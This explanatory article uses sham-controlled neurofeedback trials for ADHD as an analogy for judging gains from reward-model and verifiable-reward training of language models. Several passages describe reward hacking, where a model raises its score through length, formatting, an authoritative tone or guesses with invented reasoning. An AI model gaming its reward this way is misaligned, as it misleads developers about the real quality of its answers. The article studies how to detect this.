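# Sham-feedback controls from neurofeedback trials as a test of reward-model gains

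## What do neurofeedback and training on a reward model have in common?

In neurofeedback, people watch a live measurement of their own brain activity and try to change it. Therapists have used it for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), epilepsy and recovery after stroke, and healthy people have tried it hoping to think better. In reinforcement learning, as AI developers apply it to language models, a program scores a model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both forms of training reward a measurement because nobody can directly reward what matters, such as a child's attention or the quality of an answer.

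The *target state* is what the training aims to change, and the *proxy signal* is the measured quantity that earns the reward. Researchers in both fields hope that training on the proxy signal will also change the target state. Westwood, Aggensteiner and colleagues report in *Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* that nearly five decades of research on ADHD have not produced agreement on whether neurofeedback works. The dispute has given the field some useful checks, chiefly sham feedback, which does not depend on the person's own brain signal, and raters who do not know who received it. Whether those checks carry over to language models depends on how closely the components of the two kinds of training correspond.

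### A neurofeedback session, step by step

The most common version of neurofeedback uses electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up faint voltage changes from the brain. Software splits the recording into frequency bands, including theta (from 4 to 7 or 8 cycles per second) and beta (from 13 to 20 or 30, depending on the protocol). Some children with ADHD seem to show more theta and less beta than their peers, and researchers have tied theta to low alertness and beta to attention. A popular protocol trains children to lower their theta/beta ratio, which is theta activity divided by beta activity.

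Janssen, Bink and colleagues (2016), in *Learning curves of theta/beta neurofeedback in children with ADHD*, followed 38 children in the Netherlands through about 30 such sessions each. A trainer fixes one electrode at the top of the head (position Cz) and others around the eyes to pick up eye movements. A one-minute recording provides the baseline for that day. The child then does ten two-minute runs, each consisting of four 30-second trials. During a trial, the software keeps recomputing the theta/beta measure and displays it as simple graphics. If the average over the trial falls far enough below the baseline, a sun appears and the child earns credits.

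The Dutch trial used the index (theta − beta) / (theta + beta), which rises and falls with the plain ratio but stays between −1 and 1. With the children's average baseline values, 1.71 for theta and 0.67 for beta (in microvolts squared), the ratio is about 2.6 and the index about 0.44. The first target was a 3% reduction in the index, to roughly 0.42. Even with an index this simple, several different changes in the brain could earn the same reward. A child with those values could meet the target by lowering theta to 1.66, raising beta to 0.69, or some mixture of the two, and the same sun would appear each time.

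The threshold also moves. In the Dutch trial it rose after a run with four successes, or after two successive runs with three each, and fell after similar stretches of failure. It ranged from 3% to 52%, and harder levels earned more credits. Some systems adjust the threshold much faster. *Effects of a novel non-pharmacological intervention* describes a protocol that can change it every two seconds to hold the success rate at 80%. A child on such a system will succeed about 80% of the time whether or not the brain signal has changed since the first week, so the number of rewards is a poor measure of learning.

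Nobody has to tell the child what to do mentally. *EEG-Neurofeedback as a Tool to Modulate Cognition and Behavior* (Enriquez-Geppert, Huster and Herrmann, 2017) gives the usual explanation, operant conditioning, in which a response becomes more likely when a reward follows it. At first the signal drifts and crosses the threshold by chance. A reward follows each crossing, and over many repetitions the child gets better at returning to the same state.

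A neurofeedback system can be divided into five parts: the recording, the removal of artefacts, the extraction of the feature to train, the feedback display and the person. Artefact removal matters because blinks and tense muscles produce voltages at the same frequencies as brain activity. If the software doesn't remove them, people may train their eye movements instead of their brains. The children in *The neuronal mechanisms underlying improvement of impulsivity in ADHD by theta/beta neurofeedback* steered a cartoon character or a car with their theta and beta brain waves, and saw an unhappy face whenever they moved too much.

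Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) replaces the electrodes with a scanner that tracks blood oxygen. It can measure deeper and smaller regions, but with a delay. *Mechanisms of brain self-regulation* (Sitaram, Sanchez-Corzo and colleagues, 2024) puts the start of the blood response at about one second after the neural activity and its peak at about six, whereas EEG has millisecond resolution. One variant of neurofeedback, decoded neurofeedback, can use either kind of recording. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers first train a classifier to estimate something from brain activity, such as how much a person likes a face. During the session, the classifier's output sets the size of a circle, and the person knows only that the circle should grow. Because a trained program converts the brain activity into the reward, this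 is probably the closest human equivalent of a reward model.

### One round of training on a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities set by its weights, the numbers inside the model. It will usually give eight different answers to a hard question asked eight times. Reinforcement learning uses that variation, much as neurofeedback uses the random drift of a brain signal. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a loop in which the model receives a prompt and samples an answer, a scoring function returns one number for the whole answer, and an algorithm changes the weights to make successful answers more likely.

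How strongly training reinforces or discourages each answer depends on the algorithm. One widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) describes it for the case where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and three are right. GRPO subtracts the group average, 0.375, from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so each right answer gets about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Every token in an answer gets the same value, so an unnecessary step in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every value is zero and the reward from that problem doesn't change the model.

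Like the adaptive threshold in neurofeedback, GRPO grades each attempt against the trainee's current performance rather than a fixed standard. Developers usually also add a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The loop then repeats with the next batch of prompts.

### Where the score comes from

The scoring function can be a *reward model*, a second model that developers train on human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The standard recipe assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), which depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if A leads by one point, it has a 73% chance. Once trained, the reward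 model can score millions of answers that no person has read. Training a model on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it made training on a scoring function practical for models that follow instructions.

A *verifiable reward* needs no second model. The score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches a known solution, the code passes its tests, or a proof checker accepts the proof. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) traces a shift towards such rewards through DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and Tulu 3, an openly published training recipe. Learned scores are still used, however. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a recent model, describes task-specific verifiers for work with checkable answers and a reward model built from preference pairs for work without them.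 *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) outlines a middle option, in which a language model judges each explicit criterion in a rubric and the verdicts are added up to give a score.

Most of the evidence on random rewards, which bears heavily on the comparison with sham feedback, comes from training on verifiable rewards, so those results are not findings about reward models. A check on the final answer to a mathematics problem measures at least part of what the developer wants, whereas a reward model's score is a prediction of somebody's opinion and may be badly wrong about kinds of answer that were rare in its training data.

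Verifiable rewards are still proxy signals. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker of final answers ignores the steps that led to them, so a lucky guess with an invented derivation receives the same reward as a valid argument. The paper defines the "proxy gap" for any prompt and answer as the answer's true value minus its measured reward. Training becomes harmful when it shifts the model towards answers with higher reward but lower true value.

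### The shared structure

Neurofeedback researchers describe their method in terms of reinforcement learning. In the scheme Sitaram and colleagues summarise, the states are patterns of brain activity, the actions are mental, and the reward is a function of the state plus some noise. *Reinforcement learning for adaptive threshold control of restorative brain-computer interfaces* models this noise explicitly. Because equipment reads the brain imperfectly, the action the therapist wants to train is rewarded with some probability, and the wrong action with a smaller probability. In this model, feedback can teach only to the extent that the two probabilities differ. The same description fits a reward model that sometimes scores a poor answer above a good one.

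Imperfect measurement also allows *signal gaming*, which means raising the proxy signal in a way that leaves the target state unchanged or makes it worse. In machine learning, this is usually called reward hacking. It requires no intent to cheat. For example, a child in neurofeedback training may find that holding their eyes still in a certain way makes the sun appear on the screen, without realizing that their brain activity had little to do with it.

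| | Theta/beta neurofeedback | Training on a reward model | Training on a verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | A child with ADHD | A language model | A language model |
| What varies between attempts | Mental strategy and random drift in brain activity | The sampled answer | The sampled answer |
| Proxy signal | The theta/beta ratio | The predicted human preference | The result of an automatic check |
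| Reward | A sun and credits | A score that feeds the update | A score, often 0 or 1, that feeds the update |
| Target state | Attention in daily life | Answers that are in fact good | Problem-solving ability |
| A route to signal gaming | Eye movements or muscle tension | Length, formatting, a tone of authority | A guess with made-up reasoning |

The two methods differ in whether the measure being trained is thought to help produce the behaviour. Therapists train the theta/beta ratio because they think it is part of the mechanism of attention, so changing it should change behaviour. A reward model scores an answer after it has been written, so the score plays no part in producing that answer.

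### Three explanations for an improvement

Suppose the training ends and something looks better. The parents report a calmer child, or the model's average reward has doubled. Broadly, there are three explanations:

- The target state changed because of the feedback, that is, because rewards depended on what the trainee did.
- The target state changed for non-specific reasons, which would have operated whatever the rewards depended on.
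- Only the proxy signal changed.

*Consensus on the reporting and experimental design*, a checklist by Ros, Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues that some 80 researchers agreed on, sorts the causes of improvement after neurofeedback into five groups. Only one involves training a particular brain signal. The other four are non-specific: the neurofeedback setting (a trainer, impressive equipment), the general benefits of mental exercise together with placebo responses, the effect of taking the same test twice, and natural change such as a child growing up. A language model has no placebo response and does not mature between tests. But a long run of updates on mathematics prompts could plausibly teach it to lay out its answers in the form a test requires, regardless of which answers were rewarded.

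In both fields, the proxy signal can change as intended even if the outcome it stands for does not improve. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which one verifier supplied the rewards during training and a panel of stronger judges assessed the result. Even when the training verifier was strong, judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who worked without it preferred the model from before training. In neurofeedback, Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues count a protocol as operational if the EEG changes in line with the instructions, but note that changes in thinking or behaviour do not always follow. Ros and colleagues accordingly ask researchers to report brain and behavioural outcomes under separate headings, along with the correlation between them.

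Several of these explanations can hold at once. A child might benefit from a trainer's attention and also learn to relax the muscles that contaminate the recording, so one control is not enough. If a group with *contingent feedback*, meaning feedback that depends on what the trainee did, raises its proxy signal more than a sham group does, the link between behaviour and reward had an effect, but the trainees may have learned only to game the signal. Measuring the target state independently guards against mistaking this for a change in that state. Without a sham group, however, that measurement cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of taking part.

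### Who has compared the two fields

No one appears to have compared sham-controlled neurofeedback trials with training on a reward model. The comparison is an analogy drawn from separate literatures, and its usefulness has to be argued point by point. In related work, Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, gave two copies of a language model the same rewards, but only one copy's answers controlled them. That design came from experiments on learned helplessness in dogs, not from neurofeedback.

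*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) brought neurofeedback to language models. Each model saw a series of sentences with labels computed from its own internal activity, and was then asked to produce activity that matched a given label. The models could do this to a degree, and did better for some directions of activity than for others. The experiment tested whether models can control their own activity within a conversation, with no reward training and no change to the weights.

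Aoki and colleagues objected that a model could pass much of that test by writing a sentence whose content suited the label. They therefore made four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave them only a numerical score after each turn. Depending on the condition, the score rewarded internal activity that a classifier labelled positive, rewarded the opposite, or was a random number between 0 and 100. On the sentiment data, the classifier's positive reading at the models' middle layer rose over the turns in all three conditions. Elsewhere, some differences between conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and datasets. If the researchers had run only the condition that rewarded positive activity, the rise would have looked like successful self-control.

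## What does a sham-feedback arm hold constant, and what can it show?

Aoki and colleagues gave their language models random scores, which served the same purpose as a *sham arm*. In a neurofeedback trial, people in the sham arm wear the same electrodes, attend the same number of sessions and hear the same encouragement as people in the *active arm*, who receive contingent feedback. Any improvement in the sham arm is a *non-specific effect*.

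Changes in the proxy signal need a sham comparison as much as changes in symptoms do. In *Alpha power increases spontaneously during a neurofeedback session* (2026), people tried to enlarge a circle on a screen. For some, the circle grew with the strength of their alpha rhythm (brain activity at 8 to 12 cycles per second). For the others, it followed recordings from an earlier study. As the title reports, alpha power rises during a session without help from training.

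### Five rival explanations and six kinds of control

*Control Freaks* (Sorger, Scharnowski and colleagues, 2019) lists five factors that researchers may need to rule out before they credit the feedback. The paper is about fMRI, but many of its conclusions also apply to EEG.

- **Motivation and perceived success.** People try harder when they think they are doing well, and give up when they think they are failing.
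- **Specificity of the signal.** Learning to control any brain signal might help as much as learning to control this one.
- **Expectation.** Brain training with expensive equipment is impressive, and people who expect to get better often report that they have.
- **General bodily effects.** Breathing, heart rate and arousal can alter both the brain signal and the behaviour.
- **Practice of a strategy.** Someone who spends hours practising calm concentration may benefit from the practice alone.

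No single comparison group deals with all five. The table sets out what each one can do.

| Control condition | Motivation and perceived success | Specificity of the signal | Expectation | General bodily effects | Practice of a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No | No | No | No | No |
| Sham feedback, yoked or artificial | Yes, if nobody notices | Only whether the person's own signal is needed | Yes, if nobody notices | Yes, except those learned through the feedback | Partly, if both arms use the same strategy |
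| Feedback from another brain signal | Yes, if it is as easy to control | Yes | Yes, if it is as easy to control | Yes | Partly, if both arms use the same strategy |
| Non-neural feedback | Yes, if it is as easy to control | Only brain against body | Yes, if it seems as impressive | Yes | No |
| Training in the opposite direction | Yes, if it is as easy | Yes | Yes, if people don't know what to expect | Mostly | No |
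| Mental rehearsal without feedback | Partly at best | No | Partly at best | Yes, if done in the scanner | Yes |

A no-training group continues its usual treatment or is put on a waiting list. This comparison controls for none of the factors in the table, but it shows how much patients would have changed over time without the training. Sorger and colleagues defend the comparison with usual treatment because clinics most need to know whether neurofeedback improves on existing care. They are warier of waiting lists, which can make a treatment look better than it is. For example, a depressed patient has a reason not to recover if they must still be depressed in three months to qualify for the training.

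Training in the opposite direction gives much stronger evidence. Sorger and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group learned to produce a brain pattern associated with liking a face, and another learned to produce one associated with disliking it. Faces that people had previously rated as neutral became more attractive to the first group and less attractive to the second. A general belief in the training could hardly explain changes in both directions, provided that nobody knew which direction they were being trained in. Doctors are understandably reluctant to train patients in a direction that could worsen their symptoms, though there is little evidence that fMRI training has done harm in either direction.

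Feedback from another brain region gives the control group a signal it can learn to control. This matters if the feeling of mastery is itself therapeutic, and results so far are mixed. Children with ADHD improved whichever of two regions they learned to control, while depressed adults improved with feedback from the amygdala but not from a region of the parietal cortex. It is hard to find a second region that is unrelated to the first and equally easy to control. In several studies the control group never learned to regulate its region, so it also had less success and more frustration.

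Non-neural feedback, such as feedback on muscle tension or heart rate, has a different weakness as a control because some forms of it reduce anxiety and depression. Equal improvement in the two groups could therefore mean that both treatments worked or that neither did.

Of these controls, only mental rehearsal can show whether the strategy would have worked without feedback. Participants receive the same written instructions as the active arm but practise without a display. Of 99 fMRI studies in a review that Sorger and colleagues cite, 17 used this control. Its drawback is that participants who see no feedback have less reason to try hard or to expect much.

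Researchers can also compare trained and untrained outcomes in the same people instead of comparing groups. One team rewarded people for producing the visual-cortex pattern that goes with stripes tilted at 70 degrees, without telling them what the reward was for, and then tested how well they saw stripes at several angles. Only sensitivity to the trained angle improved. Expectation or effort would have improved sensitivity to the other angles too.

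### What sham feedback leaves open

Sham feedback has two main forms. In *yoked feedback*, each person in the sham arm watches a recording of the feedback someone in the active arm earned. If a child in the active arm collected 23 suns in a session, the yoked child also gets 23, at the same moments. In *artificial sham feedback*, a computer program generates feedback that imitates the speed and size of the real signal's fluctuations.

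Jones, Vandewouw and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy*, chose yoked feedback for a trial in borderline personality disorder because it equalises apparent success between the arms. A control group training a different brain region might find the task harder and become discouraged. Each sham participant needs an earlier active participant whose feedback can be copied, so the randomisation schedule never lets the sham arm have more participants than the active arm.

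*Neurotherapeutics for ADHD* (2022) says that yoked feedback matches motivation, visual stimulation and placebo effects, and rules out global effects on the brain. The last claim seems too strong. A sham arm does match the arousal that comes from lying in a scanner or staring at a moving bar. But someone in the active arm may discover that slow breathing moves the bar, and will then breathe slowly for the rest of the session. The yoked partner can't learn this, because their breathing doesn't affect the bar. The two arms will then differ in breathing, and the sham arm can't remove that difference because the feedback caused it.

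Yoked participants also control nothing, so if the active arm does better, the cause may be control over this particular signal or the experience of controlling something. The same review notes that yoked feedback cannot show whether the trained region matters, and recommends training a different region or the opposite direction to test that. A sham arm cannot show whether the strategy would have worked without feedback. Feedback may have helped people find a good strategy that a therapist could have taught them quickly.

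### The two differences, and the assumption behind them

A sham-controlled trial yields two relevant estimates. The *proxy difference* is the average change in the proxy signal in the active arm minus the average change in the sham arm. The *target difference* is the same subtraction for a measure of the target state, such as an ADHD symptom score.

It is natural to read the target difference as the specific effect of the feedback. That reading takes for granted that effects add up. Call the non-specific change *n* and the change due to contingent feedback *s*. The sham arm changes by *n*, the active arm by *n* + *s*, and subtraction leaves *s*. *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?* separates this additivity assumption from another one, that the placebo effect is equally large in every arm. If both assumptions fail, the calculation becomes:

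target difference = *s* + *i* + (*n* in the active arm − *n* in the sham arm)

The term *i* is any extra change, positive or negative, that appears only when specific and non-specific effects occur together. Suppose expectation alone would lower a child's symptom score by 7 points and feedback alone would lower it by 4, but no child can improve by more than 9. The active arm then improves by 9 and the sham arm by 7, so the measured benefit is 2 points, half of what feedback would achieve alone. Children who expect to succeed might also persist long enough to learn something from the feedback, which would make *i* positive and the measured benefit larger than feedback alone would produce. Ros and colleagues allow for all of these cases in neurofeedback.

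*How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* describes the balanced placebo design, which pain researchers can use to test directly whether drug and placebo effects add together. Half the people receive the drug, and within each half, some believe they are getting it and some believe they are not. In *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014) gave 48 volunteers painful injections of salt water into a jaw muscle, with or without a local anaesthetic, and varied what they told them. They hypothesised that the total effect would be smaller than the sum of the drug effect and the placebo effect. A neurofeedback version would have to give some people real feedback while telling them it was meaningless, and few would practise for thirty sessions if they were told that.

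Without additivity, the target difference is still useful because it measures what contingent feedback adds for people who think their feedback may be real. The difference may not be the same in a clinic where every patient knows the feedback is real.

### An invented trial with four possible results

In a hypothetical trial, 80 children with ADHD train for 30 sessions to lower their theta/beta ratio, 40 with real feedback and 40 with yoked feedback. Before and after, teachers score each child's symptoms from 0 to 54 without knowing which arm the child is in. In the sham arm, the ratio falls by 0.10 on average and the symptom score by 7 points. The table shows four possible results for the active arm.

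| Result | Fall in ratio, active arm | Proxy difference | Fall in symptoms, active arm | Target difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither differs | 0.10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Only the proxy differs | 0.50 | 0.40 | 7 | 0 |
| Both differ | 0.50 | 0.40 | 11 | 4 |
| Only the target differs | 0.10 | 0 | 11 | 4 |

In every row, the children who received real feedback improve by at least 7 points, so a clinic without a sham arm could report success each time.

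If neither measure differs between the arms, the feedback did not detectably teach the children to change their theta/beta ratio. The trial then can't show whether the ratio affects attention, because the active arm never lowered it further than the sham arm did. In *Assessment of the capacity to modulate brain signals*, Autenrieth, Kober and Wood (2023) got this result for the proxy signal when they sent healthy volunteers home with EEG equipment and written instructions, and neither group changed its brain rhythm during training. To prepare for this possibility, Jones and colleagues will first measure whether one session of real feedback changes connections in the brain more than sham feedback does, and will go on to the larger clinical phase only if it does.

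If both measures differ between the two arms, the contingent feedback changed the ratio and improved attention. This is good evidence that the treatment works, but weaker evidence about how it works. Contingent feedback might improve attention by rewarding children for concentrating, and the ratio might fall at the same time without contributing to the improvement. Training a third group on a different brain signal would help to settle this.

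The case where only the target differs is odd because real feedback helped, apparently without changing what it was supposed to train. Perhaps it taught a skill that the ratio doesn't measure. Or the children in the sham arm may have realised that their efforts made no difference and become discouraged, in which case the 4 points reflect harm from the sham rather than benefit from the training. The difference could also have arisen because the teachers found out who was in which arm, or by chance.

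### Where signal gaming becomes visible

Only the remaining row, where just the proxy differs, can reveal signal gaming. Suppose a child in the active arm finds that clenching the jaw makes the sun appear. Autenrieth and colleagues explain that tense muscles add power at fast frequencies such as beta, while eye movements add power at slow ones such as theta. Clenching would therefore lower the theta/beta ratio and bring out the sun, so the child clenches more often. A child in the sham arm who tries the same thing sees suns come and go regardless, and has no reason to keep clenching.

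After thirty sessions, the active arm has a lower ratio than the sham arm because contingent feedback has taught the children in it to clench their jaws. Comparing the two arms is not enough to distinguish this from genuine learning. The better the children get at gaming the signal, the larger the active arm's apparent advantage over sham feedback.

The problem is visible in the teachers' scores because jaw-clenching does not improve them. A proxy difference of 0.40 with a target difference of zero shows that the trained change did not bring the expected benefit.

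That result has two possible explanations. The children may have lowered the recorded ratio through artefacts, without changing the brain activity it was meant to measure. Or they may have changed that activity, but it has no influence on their attention. Better artefact removal might make the treatment work in the first case but not in the second, because the children would still be training activity that doesn't affect their attention.

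*Neurofeedback and attention modulate somatosensory alpha oscillations but not pain perception* (2025) reports a result of this kind. Researchers cannot use symptom scores, or the pain ratings in that study, to distinguish between the two readings. They have to examine the signal itself, for example by comparing muscle and eye activity between the arms. As a precaution, Autenrieth and colleagues awarded points to participants training a rhythm of 12 to 15 cycles per second only while separate bars on the display for theta and beta stayed below a limit. Theta/beta training cannot use this safeguard because those two bands are the signal, so it would need a separate recording of the muscles and eyes. Training in both directions would not distinguish between the readings either, since people can tense their muscles to push a signal one way and relax them to push it the other.

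Gaming can also go undetected in a successful trial. If half of the children in the active arm learned to concentrate and the other half learned to clench, both differences would be positive, and the average would not show that the two halves had learned different things.

### Keeping participants, staff and raters in the dark

The comparison assumes that the arms differ only in their feedback. If people in the sham arm work out that their feedback is fake, they may stop trying and stop expecting to improve. The non-specific effect is then smaller in the sham arm, so subtracting that arm's improvement from the real arm's overstates the effect of the training.

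Sorger and colleagues cite three studies in which yoked participants realised that the display did not respond to them and five in which they did not, and criticise many others for not reporting whether they asked. Participants can detect a sham more easily from a display that updates every two seconds than from a summary at the end of a block. But controlling a brain signal is hard, so real feedback can also feel unresponsive, and participants who feel they are failing will not necessarily conclude that the feedback is a sham.

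What participants know beforehand also matters, because someone who has heard about a sham group may spend the session looking for signs that they are in it. In the study of spontaneous alpha increases, participants agreed in advance that the researchers would withhold some details, and the researchers did not tell them there was a sham group. In the pain study, the researchers told volunteers that the study compared two kinds of neurofeedback.

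Staff can reveal which participants are getting real feedback through their tone of voice or by encouraging one group more. Ros and colleagues cite an ADHD trial in which an off-site consultant, who never met the children, programmed the feedback devices in advance. Few neurofeedback programs make this arrangement easy. In the trial by Jones and colleagues, the imaging staff know the schedule, but the clinical staff and the people who rate symptoms do not.

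The choice of rater matters most for the target difference. A *blinded outcome* is a measurement of the target state by a person or system that has no information about which arm is being measured. Parents who have taken their child to thirty sessions of neurofeedback are unlikely to rate the child impartially if they know the feedback was real. In another study that Ros and colleagues quote, trained observers coded children's behaviour in class without knowing which group each child was in, and the children didn't know they were being watched.

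### Measuring whether the blind held

Researchers can ask participants which arm they think they were in, and summarise the answers with Bang's blinding index. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, give the formula, which applies to each arm separately:

index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

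An index of 0 means right and wrong guesses balance, 1 means everyone guessed correctly, and −1 means everyone guessed wrong. As a rule of thumb, values between −0.2 and 0.2 indicate successful blinding, though some researchers accept values between −0.3 and 0.3.

In the home-training study by Autenrieth and colleagues, 10 of 19 people in the active arm guessed correctly. Counting the other 9 as wrong gives (10 − 9) / 19, or about 0.05. In the control arm, where the feedback came from a randomly chosen frequency band, 14 of 19 guessed correctly, which gives (14 − 5) / 19, or about 0.47. The active arm's figure is acceptable, but the control arm's is well outside either limit.

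Autenrieth and colleagues nevertheless classified the blinding as successful, because a statistical test found no significant difference between the two arms in the share of correct guesses (10 out of 19 and 14 out of 19). The test would also have found no difference if all 38 people had guessed correctly, so it cannot show that the blinding worked.

Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, object that Bang's index assumes people with no information choose each arm equally often, when optimists may mostly guess that they got the real treatment. In an acupuncture trial that both papers analyse, all 42 people with real acupuncture thought it was real, and so did 19 of the 21 with sham. Bang's index is 1 in the active arm, which looks like a complete failure of blinding, and −0.81 in the sham arm. But the two groups believed nearly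 the same thing, so belief can explain little of any difference between them. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues, who include the inventor of the index, agree on this point and recommend adding the two values, which gives 0.19 here.

Petroff and colleagues prefer to take the share of the active arm who think they had the real treatment and subtract the share of the sham arm who think so. For the home-training study, that is 10/19 − 5/19, or 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.51. The data are compatible with no leak and with a very large one. They would also drop the "don't know" option, because its popularity depends on who is asking. In their heart trial, 29% of patients chose it at one hospital and 72% at another.

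Timing complicates all of these measures. Patients who feel much better after thirty sessions may correctly guess that they had the real treatment, even if no one told them. Petroff and colleagues therefore recommend asking patients to guess soon after the procedure, before its effects can appear. Jones and colleagues ask at the end of the single neurofeedback session, and also ask people how confident they are.

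### When a difference of zero means something

The zeros in the invented trial are estimates, and each needs a confidence interval. Suppose children's changes in symptom score have a standard deviation of 8 points. With 40 children per arm, the 95% interval around a target difference of zero runs from about −3.6 to 3.6. If clinicians consider 4 points the smallest worthwhile improvement, this result makes a worthwhile benefit unlikely. With 12 children per arm, the interval would run from about −6.8 to 6.8. A difference of zero would then be compatible with substantial benefit or substantial harm, and would not justify accusing anybody of gaming the signal.

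Neurofeedback studies are often too small to reliably detect even a large effect. Sorger and colleagues calculate that a trial needs 26 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. *The Potential of Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy-Based Neurofeedback* (Kohl, Mehler and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 22 studies with a total of 441 participants, or about 20 per study. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy uses light to measure blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. Adding control groups increases the number of participants a trial needs. The most thorough design that Sorger and colleagues found compared neurofeedback for pain with five other conditions, but it had only four to eight people in each group, and the researchers who ran it could not replicate their result.

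Positive findings should also be reported with intervals. Jones and colleagues will proceed to their clinical phase if real feedback beats sham by at least half a standard deviation on either of two measures of brain connectivity. With the planned 26 people per arm, an estimate of 0.5 would have an interval of about −0.05 to 1.05. They intend to base their conclusions mainly on effect sizes and intervals, which is sensible given how wide that interval is.

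The evidence that a blind held has the same weakness. *Enhancing the response inhibition skill of soccer players with repeated tDCS* (2026), a trial of electrical brain stimulation, reports a Bang index of 0.08 in an active arm of 12 people and treats the blinding as successful because the interval includes zero. But the interval runs from −0.40 to 0.57, which is too wide to rule out that many of them correctly guessed their arm.

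### What the CRED-nf checklist requires

Ros and colleagues' CRED-nf checklist covers most of these precautions in its 23 items. It marks 16 as essential, at least in part or for some kinds of study, and 7 as encouraged.

Under the essential items, researchers must include a control group or condition and use a double blind wherever the design permits. They must also justify the number of participants, ideally from the smallest effect that would matter, or call the study a pilot. Ros and colleagues advise against relying on effect sizes from earlier publications, because journals tend to publish favorable results. For clinical trials, researchers must also register their methods and planned analyses in advance.

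Another essential item requires researchers to compare the arms with each other, not only each arm with its own starting point. Suppose the theta/beta ratio falls by a statistically significant 0.30 in the active arm and by a non-significant 0.20 in the sham arm. The difference between the arms is just 0.10 and may well be noise, so these results don't show that only real feedback worked. The checklist also requires researchers to report changes in the signal they used for feedback. Some studies had reported only changes in other brain activity, so readers couldn't tell whether anyone had learned the task.

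Researchers must say in advance what size of change in the target state would count as meaningful, and report whether the observed change was that large. They must also report the correlation between brain and behavioural results.

Three of the precautions that matter most for detecting signal gaming are only encouraged: using raters who don't know which arm each participant is in, checking whether participants guessed their group, and comparing artefacts between groups. Researchers must describe how they removed artefacts, but not whether the active arm produced more of them. A trial could therefore meet every essential requirement and find that real feedback lowered the theta/beta ratio without improving attention, yet readers couldn't tell whether the ratio fell because the children had learned to change their brain activity or because they had tensed their jaws.

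## What did neurofeedback trials find once sham feedback and blinded ratings were used?

Most trials of neurofeedback for ADHD fall short of these standards, usually because the people rating symptoms knew who had received the treatment. One exception is *Double-Blind Placebo-Controlled Randomized Clinical Trial of Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, by Arnold and colleagues (2021). They began recruiting at two sites in 2014 and randomly assigned 144 children aged 7 to 10 to real theta/beta training or a sham, with 38 sessions planned for each child. Two children dropped out early, leaving 84 in the active arm and 58 in the sham arm. The researchers admitted only children with moderate or severe ADHD and a theta/beta ratio of at least 4.5, which rules out the objection that the children had no raised ratio to lower.

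### A sham that reacted when the child moved

Children in the sham arm saw the same screens as the others, but another child's earlier EEG controlled the display and the rewards. A child who moved and saw no reaction might soon suspect that the feedback was fake, so the software added each child's own muscle artefacts to the borrowed recording (Medical Xpress, 2021). An off-site researcher programmed the treatment over the internet, so the trainers didn't know which treatment a child was getting either. The blinding seems to have worked. *25-Month Follow-up of Double-Blind Randomized Controlled Trial* (2023), a later report on the same children, found that only about a quarter of guesses about the sham treatment had been right.

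Because the sham feedback combined a borrowed recording with the participant's real artefacts, muscle activity affected the display in both arms, unlike in an ordinary yoked design. Both groups therefore had a chance to learn to sit still, and any benefit from doing so should largely cancel out when one arm's improvement is subtracted from the other's.

Parent and teacher ratings of the children's inattention improved in both arms by about 1.5 standard deviations (d = 1.5), a very large change by the standards of psychology. The difference between the arms was d = 0.01. On a clinical scale of overall improvement, 61% of the active arm and 54% of the sham arm counted as responders, a gap that could easily be chance (p = .36).

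The trial had no untreated group, so we can't tell exactly what produced the improvement. The researchers had selected children with high inattention scores from both parents and teachers, and extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. Growing older and practising a dull task with an encouraging adult for 38 sessions could also have helped the children.

### The follow-ups and the difference in medication

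Neurofeedback is slow and expensive, but its supporters often say its advantage over drugs is that the benefits last, so Arnold and colleagues planned follow-ups. At 13 months, the difference in inattention had grown to d = 0.23 in favour of real training (p = .412), which implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.8. This is weak evidence for a delayed benefit, but it doesn't rule one out.

At 25 months, the researchers assessed 120 of the 142 children, off medication. Parents still reported large improvements in inattention since the start of the trial (d = 1.63 in the active arm and d = 1.42 in the sham arm), and the arms did not differ significantly. The response rate was now higher in the sham arm, at 66% against 58.6%.

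The active arm looked consistently better than the sham arm only on medication use. At 13 months, the active arm needed significantly less medication (p = .012). At 25 months, 38.6% of the active arm and 57.1% of the sham arm needed medication (p = .059). Half of the sham arm needed more medication than at the start, compared with about a third of the active arm (p = .084).

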